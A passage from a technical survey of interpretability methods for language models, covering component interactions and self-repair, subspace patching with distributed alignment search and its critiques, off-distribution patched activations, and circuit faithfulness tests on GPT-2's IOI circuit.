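Components interact, so their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated MLP layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating only layer 1 lowered the metric by 0.374, and ablating only layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. These add up to 0.891, but ablating both layers lowered the metric by 1.107. The extra 0.216 is the interaction between the layers, each of which matters more when the other is ablated.

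Patching more components can also have a smaller effect. Replacing the outputs of the IOI circuit's 26 heads with their values on the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit account for this result. Ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. Ablating them after the circuit had been ablated raised it by 1.08, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. Because their effect depends on the state of the circuit, no single number describes what these heads contribute. The same problem affects circuit faithfulness scores, which also come from ablating many components together.

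### Backup heads

The best-known interactions in the IOI task come from compensation, a change in later components that offsets the removal of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that became more important after they removed the three name movers, and called eight of them backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these heads can mask the effect of removing the name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

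Testing heads one at a time in the intact model can't reveal a perfectly dormant backup, because removing it changes nothing, just like removing a head that has no role in the task. Gong and colleagues prove that the two kinds of head can also have identical activations and gradients. They therefore measured each head's effect with and without the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect increased when the name movers were absent.

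This ranking placed a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, in which compensation depended on what the removed block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

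However, the eight backup heads don't all behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup, as its NIE grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Wang and colleagues selected the eight using a threshold they called arbitrary, so agreement with their list is only a rough test of a method.

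### Compensation in larger models and on ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated whole layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. To see how the other layers responded, they measured each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the answer's logit without passing through later layers.

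"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that after an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

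The result also ruled out dropout as an explanation of why models compensate, because the Chinchilla model had been trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads in several models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the right token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

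They identified two mechanisms that don't require another component to take over the head's function. One is the normalisation before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, with 0.5 coming from the head, and removing the head makes the other contributions grow by 2%. They rise from 9.5 to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The paper's rough estimate is that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

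In the other mechanism, later neurons partly cancel what the head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair on a given token, but they differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

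They also offered a more speculative reason why models might have backups. Each layer may correct whatever is still wrong with the answer building up in the residual stream. A later head that can copy names would then do so whenever an earlier head had not. They acknowledged evidence against this idea as a general account. Heads that attend to the previous token, for example, don't seem to have backups.

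### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, later components already respond to a signal in the intact model, and many of them counteract it. When an ablation weakens the signal, these components counteract it less.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values and measured what each later unit, usually a neuron, contributed to the verdict. They described the results with a straight line:

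E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ, the strength of the core signal, is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the core's values on the two statements, and −1 when the core has its value from the partner statement. The slope γ measures how the later unit responds to the core, and "own" is the later unit's contribution at the midpoint. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own was −0.404 on true statements and γ was −0.399. The line therefore gives a contribution of −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 at the midpoint and almost 0 after a full swap. The neuron only stops opposing the answer, although this looks like compensation.

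Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16, which pass the signal on and make the damage worse. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, they swapped the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and examined ten heads in the last two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The slope of head 10.7, the negative name mover, was seven times as steep as any other.

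The account also explains why different ablations can produce different amounts of compensation. Suppose a core neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing the 4 with the average, 3, sets λ to 0. Replacing it with zero sets λ to −3, well past the −1 that results from exchanging the two statements. Zero ablation therefore does more than remove the neuron's signal, and its strength on this scale varies between prompt pairs.

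The straight line is an approximation. It predicted the contributions that Ahmad and colleagues had held out at intermediate values of λ, but a slightly curved line predicted them better. Beyond a full swap, the responses levelled off and the law failed. The 81 units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other neurons.

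### Where the accounts disagree

The main dispute is whether an ablation activates unused backups or reduces opposition that was already there. Fitting the affine law can't distinguish the two. If own were 0.1 and γ were −0.1, a unit would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.1 at the midpoint. It would fit the law exactly and also meet Gong and colleagues' description of a dormant backup. To show that a unit opposed the answer beforehand, researchers must find a negative contribution in the intact model, as there is for head 10.7. Head 10.2 also has a negative slope, but it helped a little before the name movers' removal and more afterwards.

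Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each process contributes. They zeroed the outputs of ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the leading answer but now suppressed it less, and about 0.14 came from normalisation. The remaining 0.51 was the net change in all other heads and MLP layers.

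This split shows that the known suppression heads are only part of the explanation. The other 0.51 didn't necessarily all come from backups, because some of it may have come from neurons that also stopped opposing the answer.

Estimates of normalisation's contribution also differ: Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to it, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Differences between the experiments may explain much of this gap. Replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text tends to shorten the residual stream, but exchanging a neuron's values on two nearly identical statements does not necessarily shorten it.

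Compensation may also matter less in large models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, after removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The smallest model made up for the whole loss, but the larger models had less suppression to release, and the largest was still down about 0.38 logits.

But their later components still responded. In a related test on the 12-billion-parameter model, holding selected heads at their original outputs raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Components can therefore change in ways that matter even when the net response is small.

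### What patching one site at a time cannot distinguish

Researchers often measure one head's effect and then use it to predict what happens when another head also changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines when this is justified.

Suppose component A feeds component B, and their outputs are the numbers a and b. B computes b = 2a, and in the intact model a = 1. Patching A makes B recompute its output, so the pair (a, b) stays on the line b = 2a. Patching B leaves A's output unchanged, so the pair stays on the line a = 1. Patching one component at a time therefore can't produce a pair that lies off both lines.

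Two different accounts of the model can therefore fit all the results:

y = a + b

y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

The last term is zero on both lines. Setting a to 3 makes b equal to 6, and both formulas give 9. Setting b to 5 leaves a at 1, and both give 6. But if the researcher sets a to 3 and holds b at its original value of 2, the first formula gives 5 and the second gives −3. The researcher can distinguish the formulas only by controlling both components.

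The problem grows with the number of components. If every connection is a straight line like this one, and researchers consider all formulas up to the third degree, patching one site at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of the set of formulas undetermined with two components and 71% with five.

In trained models, the points scatter around such lines, so single-site patching can detect the extra term to some extent. To measure how well, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They estimated the line for each pair and compared the size of the extra term under single-site patching and under joint patching, which replaces both outputs at once. In 171 runs, its average squared size was more than ten times as large under joint patching. This means only that the interaction would have been hard to detect with single-site patching,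 not that the models contain it.

They then looked for an interaction directly, between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers in GPT-2 small. They forced a name mover's output to a chosen value, and measured the effect of this change with the S-Inhibition head's output intact and again with it replaced. The difference between the two effects is

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

where Y is the logit difference, u and v are replacement outputs for the S-Inhibition head and the name mover, and 0 means that a head keeps its clean output. The formula has the same form as INT, but here only one other head changes instead of the whole prompt.

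In the median run, this difference was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, so the measured effect carried over almost unchanged. Some individual combinations deviated more, by up to 17.4% in the median run. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts from eight templates also found small differences, within the limits set in advance for all eight templates.

Kadu and colleagues also planned to compare these pairs with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of the differences for those heads were too close to numerical noise to settle the comparison. Under their own rules, this makes the whole result exploratory. The small differences are still good evidence that an effect measured one head at a time can sometimes be reused.

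This finding is compatible with the interaction of −2.28 for head 9.9. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the prompt for the whole model and let later heads respond to the patch, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head and fixed the name mover's output. S-Inhibition heads mainly affect where the name mover attends, and fixing its output removes that effect. The test therefore shows that the two outputs combine almost additively once both are set, but not that a name mover's output would stay the same if an S-Inhibition head changed.

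The researchers also could not have obtained the result by fitting a formula to single-site data. When they tried a third-degree polynomial, its predictions of the difference were off by a median of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 for predicting no interaction. Measuring the difference directly takes only two more runs for each combination of outputs: one with both heads replaced, and one with the earlier head replaced and the later one held at its clean output.

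## Patching a learned direction instead of a whole component

Patching the whole output of a head or an MLP layer replaces all the information in that output. Patching single neurons rarely isolates one concept, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a concept can be spread across many neurons. Many researchers therefore assume that a network encodes a concept along a direction in activation space, or in a subspace spanned by several directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

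Subspace patching puts the assumption to use. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt and replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, using the value from a source prompt. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

patched = h_base + (p_source − p_base) v, where p = v · h

Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 5), and v is (0.6, 0.8). Their projections p onto v are 2.6 and 4.6, so the patch adds 2v to the base activation, giving (4.2, 2.6). The part of the base activation at right angles to v doesn't change.

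### Learning the direction

Researchers usually don't know in advance which direction carries a concept. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed learning the direction by gradient descent. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that might describe what the network does. For the IOI task, the algorithm could first determine whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then output the name in the other position.

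For example, the base prompt could be "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source prompt could be the same except that it begins "Then, John and Mary". The variable is the position of the repeated name, John, which comes second in the base prompt and first in the source prompt. If the algorithm runs on the base prompt with the source's value for this variable, it avoids the first name, Mary, and outputs "John". If a direction in GPT-2 small carries the variable, patching it from the source prompt into the base prompt should make the model answer "John" too.

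DAS learns a matrix W that rotates the activation into new coordinates, and exchanges only some of them:

ĥ = W⁻¹ [(I − D) W h_base + D W h_source]

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate that should hold the variable and a 0 for the rest. With a single 1, this is the one-direction patch above. Training keeps the network's own weights fixed and adjusts W to minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, ĥ)

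where x is a base prompt, c is the answer that the causal model gives after the same exchange, and the sum covers N training examples. The researcher has to choose the number of coordinates beforehand, although a later version called Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that too.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new base and source pairs for which the patched network gives the causal model's answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states formally that a perfect score means the interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm. Such a match is the basis of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a network at a higher level.

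A perfect score may not settle which variable a representation encodes. Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, but could break the same representation down further into the identities of the words. The training loss is also low for any direction that produces the right output, whether or not the network normally uses it.

### A direction that works through a dormant neuron

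Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed what can go wrong with a network of three hidden neurons. It takes a number x and returns the same number:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, since it is 0 for every input. The output depends on the input only through the third. Patching either of the first two neurons alone never changes the output.

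The direction halfway between those two is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. When we patch along it from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1, the projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as if the third neuron had taken its source value, although that neuron has not changed. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected neuron and added half of it to the dormant one.

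MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the matrix W_out maps a layer's 3,072 neuron activations to an output of 768 numbers. Its null space, the set of directions in activation space that have no effect on the layer's output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a case in the IOI task. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP at the final word. This MLP sits between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues found a second direction in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the fall in logit difference as a share of its original value, so a fall of 100% would mean that the two names have equal logits.

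| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

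These rows show two of the paper's diagnostic tests. The first compares patching the direction with patching the whole component. Patching the entire MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. The second test splits the direction into a part in the null space of W_out and a remainder, then patches along the remainder only. If the direction works in the normal way, removing a part that can't affect the output should make little difference, but here it removed most of the effect.

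They also found that the disconnected part separated prompts with the two name orders much better than the part that affects the output. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Overfitting probably does not explain the main result, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

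The residual-stream direction did much better. Every direction there connects to something later in the network, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers' queries don't read, and most of the effect remained. The direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads write to it as well. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream because no earlier component can pass information around it at that position. They also recommend checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

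The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where causal tracing finds little effect. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's weight changes with interventions on a single direction in an MLP layer's neuron activations. The two were very similar from layer 20 to layer 35. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the interventions almost entirely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact.

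### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that a sound explanation can fail the test that removes the disconnected part. They applied this test to the small network's third neuron, which determines the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder from input 5 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect.

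This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1. The output is then 5, and the neuron passes. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse.

Their broader point still holds, because the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. Only one line in this small network's activation space affects the output, so every remainder lies along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the working neuron keeps 20%, so the test wrongly ranks the misleading direction higher. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP layer, where the remainder can point in any of 768 dimensions.

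Wu and colleagues also explain why sound directions often have a disconnected part. The earlier layers determine how activations vary with the input, and nothing forces this variation to avoid the null space of the next matrix. They regard the effects Makelov and colleagues found as facts about the geometry of representations. The choice of basis also matters, because rotating the small network's hidden layer can put the "illusory" direction in the place of the working neuron. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a similar change in a real transformer would have to mix activations from components with different functions.

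Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 small gets right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with scores of around 85% in their own work on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They add that measuring an effect by the percentage drop in logit difference can exaggerate it. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

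That example doesn't describe the IOI result well. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to the same signal, and three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on that pair. A direction trained this way only has to return the source prompt's answer, so it matches a causal model that does only that. It probably wouldn't work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

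They then repeated the IOI search with DAS. Interchange accuracy for name order was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP. It was about 48% for the attention layer's full output but 0% for each head alone, which suggests that the heads carry the signal jointly.

Both groups conclude that the MLP layer plays little or no role in representing name order, but they disagree about how to describe a direction in it that still changes the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two subspaces that both carry name order but normally cancel out. They find this unlikely because their account predicts that every MLP layer between two communicating components will have such a direction. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of cancellation as evidence of latent causal structure.

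The result with random weights supports the first view, because training can't have put a representation of name order in random matrices. The groups also overlap, since Geiger co-wrote the DAS paper, the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the IOI table, even the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the gradient of the output measure. As in attribution patching, the effect of patching the whole activation is roughly w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 has roughly the effect

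effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If a set of orthogonal directions spans the whole space, their effects add up to w · Δ, so one direction's effect can exceed that total only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number.

Suppose patching the whole component changes its activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends linearly on the activation with weights w = (1, 1). The whole patch then has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to that has an effect of −0.207. The activation changes only along (1, 0), and patching along that direction has an effect of 1, so the larger effect of the halfway direction doesn't show that it isolates the concept better. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and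 colleagues described this case, where the patched direction combines a disconnected direction, here (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output, with a dormant one, here (0, 1), along which the activation doesn't change.

A loss that always rewards a larger effect favours such halfway directions. In the simplest case, where w points the same way for every prompt pair, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

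½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. Across Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3.

They tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the final state from which the model computes its next token. Replacing that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt, so this effect serves as a reference value. With the usual DAS loss, the effect of patching exceeded the reference in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model. They then changed only the loss, so that training penalised the squared distance from the reference. Starting from the same initial directions, DAS then produced effects that differed from the reference by a median of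 3%.

Earlier in the network, patching one position changes the output by less than replacing the prompt does, so the reference is the measured effect of patching the whole state at that position. In six small models, the effects of directions learned by DAS exceeded this reference at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training DAS to match the reference at each site removed most of the excess, but training it to match the full effect of replacing the prompt did not. The training target therefore largely determines the size of a learned effect. Matching the reference isn't evidence of a better direction, since training for that match should bring the effect close to it.

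DAS's excess over whole-state patching changes the meaning of a published ranking. CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, compares methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how strongly their interventions change the output. At every model size, DAS's median score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's code had swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected this and retrained DAS at five model sizes, it still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19. The benchmark also reports each method's score after subtracting its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest models.

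Tanyel and Ayvaz propose the following check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, both alone and in addition to one other region of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the learned effect is reliably above zero but the reference isn't, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

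In each case, the researcher should also repeat the learned patch with later attention weights frozen at their base values, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B as it classifies the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." It gives each effect as a multiple of the effect of replacing the whole prompt.

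| Site | DAS effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Share of DAS effect lost when attention is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

On the DAS effects alone, "cherished" in layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" in layer 8. The reference values reverse the order.

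The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish that a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole hidden layer, so its ratio would be 1. Conversely, patching the residual-stream direction for name order has a larger effect than patching the whole component, even though that direction passed several independent tests.

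### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates an activation before exchanging coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function, including a highly non-linear one. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

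- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Some activation in every layer would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute the variable the algorithm uses, and select an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

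The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using an IOI algorithm whose single variable was the order of the names. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out prompts even when the Pythia models had random weights and couldn't do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to 100% only once this model was fully trained.

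In practice, a flexible map can match a network to many algorithms that it doesn't implement, but not necessarily to all of them. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps.

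Any restriction on the map is an assumption about how the network stores information. Exchanging individual neurons assumes each variable has its own neurons. A rotation assumes variables occupy linear subspaces, so it will miss or distort a variable that the network encodes along a curve. There is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so a failed linear search doesn't show that a variable is absent. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

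A useful control is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If the map scores as well there, its score on the trained network is not evidence about what that network learned. Linear maps need this control too, since they have sometimes scored above chance on random networks. Using a linear map also doesn't prevent the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, because a single direction is enough to produce them.

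### States the network never produces

A patched activation combines parts of two real activations, but the result may never occur on any real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that exchanging coordinates can produce points outside the original shape for almost every shape. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

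The problem also arises in trained models. Grant and colleagues examined patches that add the average difference between two classes, activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. In all three cases, the resulting activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

Many claims still hold if such a difference has no effect on later layers, as when it lies in the null space of the next matrix. A difference outside the null space can also be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, a patch that reduces it from 4 to 1 creates an unusual activation without changing the output.

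A patch is harmful when it activates a pathway that real inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden units that outputs class A when their sum is above zero. On real class A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third never is. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to class B inputs. This changed the output to A every time, but for one of the two kinds of class B input, only the third unit was active. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the patch had reproduced the normal pathway to A.

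A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, another number from the context affects the answer. The same patch makes the network output class A when this number is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the patch, the network never outputs C while the number is below 1. Testing the patch only in contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss this change.

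Whether a difference is harmful therefore depends on the claim. A patch that activates the third unit can be evidence that the direction can change the answer, but not that the network normally reaches A this way. The patch in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network has the same problem, because it sets the dormant neuron to 2 when every real input leaves it at 0.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the intended values of the causal variables. They call this average h_CL, for "counterfactual latent", and penalise patched activations ĥ that are far from it:

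L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

total loss = L_DAS + ε L_CL

Boundless DAS on Alpaca kept its interchange accuracy with a small weight ε, and its patched activations moved closer to natural ones. In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues used a version of the second loss alone, applied only to the coordinates that hold causal variables. This loss cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with and without it. The resulting maps also worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

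The extra loss reduces both harmful and harmless differences, and it can't rule out an active hidden pathway, because even a small change can push a unit past its threshold. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that a one-direction patch never changes an activation by more than the distance between the base and source activations. A learned direction can therefore activate a hidden pathway without producing an unusually large activation. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations differ from natural ones outside the null space, and repeating the patch in a range of contexts. They also suggest checking whether the patch activates units that are inactive on real inputs, which would have revealed the third unit in their example.

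## Testing a claim that a set of components forms a circuit

Calling a set of heads a circuit means claiming that together they carry out a behaviour without the rest of the network. Researchers usually test this by ablating everything outside the set and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three tests for their IOI circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the components in X keep their normal activations. K is a set of components that the researcher removes as an extra test, and C \ K is C without K.

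- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some K without v for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Suppose a model has two chains of components, a → b and c → d, and an idle component e. The logit difference is 3 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise.

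| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Yes: 3 and 3 | No: removing a and b leaves 3 in the model but 0 in the circuit | Yes |
| a, b, c, d | Yes: 3 and 3 | Yes | Yes: a matters once c and d are gone |
| a, b, c, d, e | Yes: 3 and 3 | Yes | No: e never matters |

The first circuit passes the test of faithfulness perfectly but leaves out half of the mechanism.

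The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so it kept 87% of the behaviour. Removing any head in it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's value for some choice of K, the set of other heads removed. Completeness is harder to test because a circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built subsets one head at a time to maximise the difference, and found one that gave a difference of 3.09, so the circuit is incomplete by their own criterion.

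They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. A researcher who compared the circuits only on faithfulness would have preferred the simpler one, even though it leaves out known parts of the mechanism.

### How the ablation changes the score

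Many papers report faithfulness as a percentage, F(C) / F(M) × 100. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness again, varying one choice at a time.

Researchers must choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node affects every later component, while ablating an edge, as in path patching, affects only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues matched the original claim most closely when they ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The median score in that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

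Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only outside the specified positions. With mean ablation, the score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average. It was also higher for prompts in which the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary … John") than for those in which it comes second.

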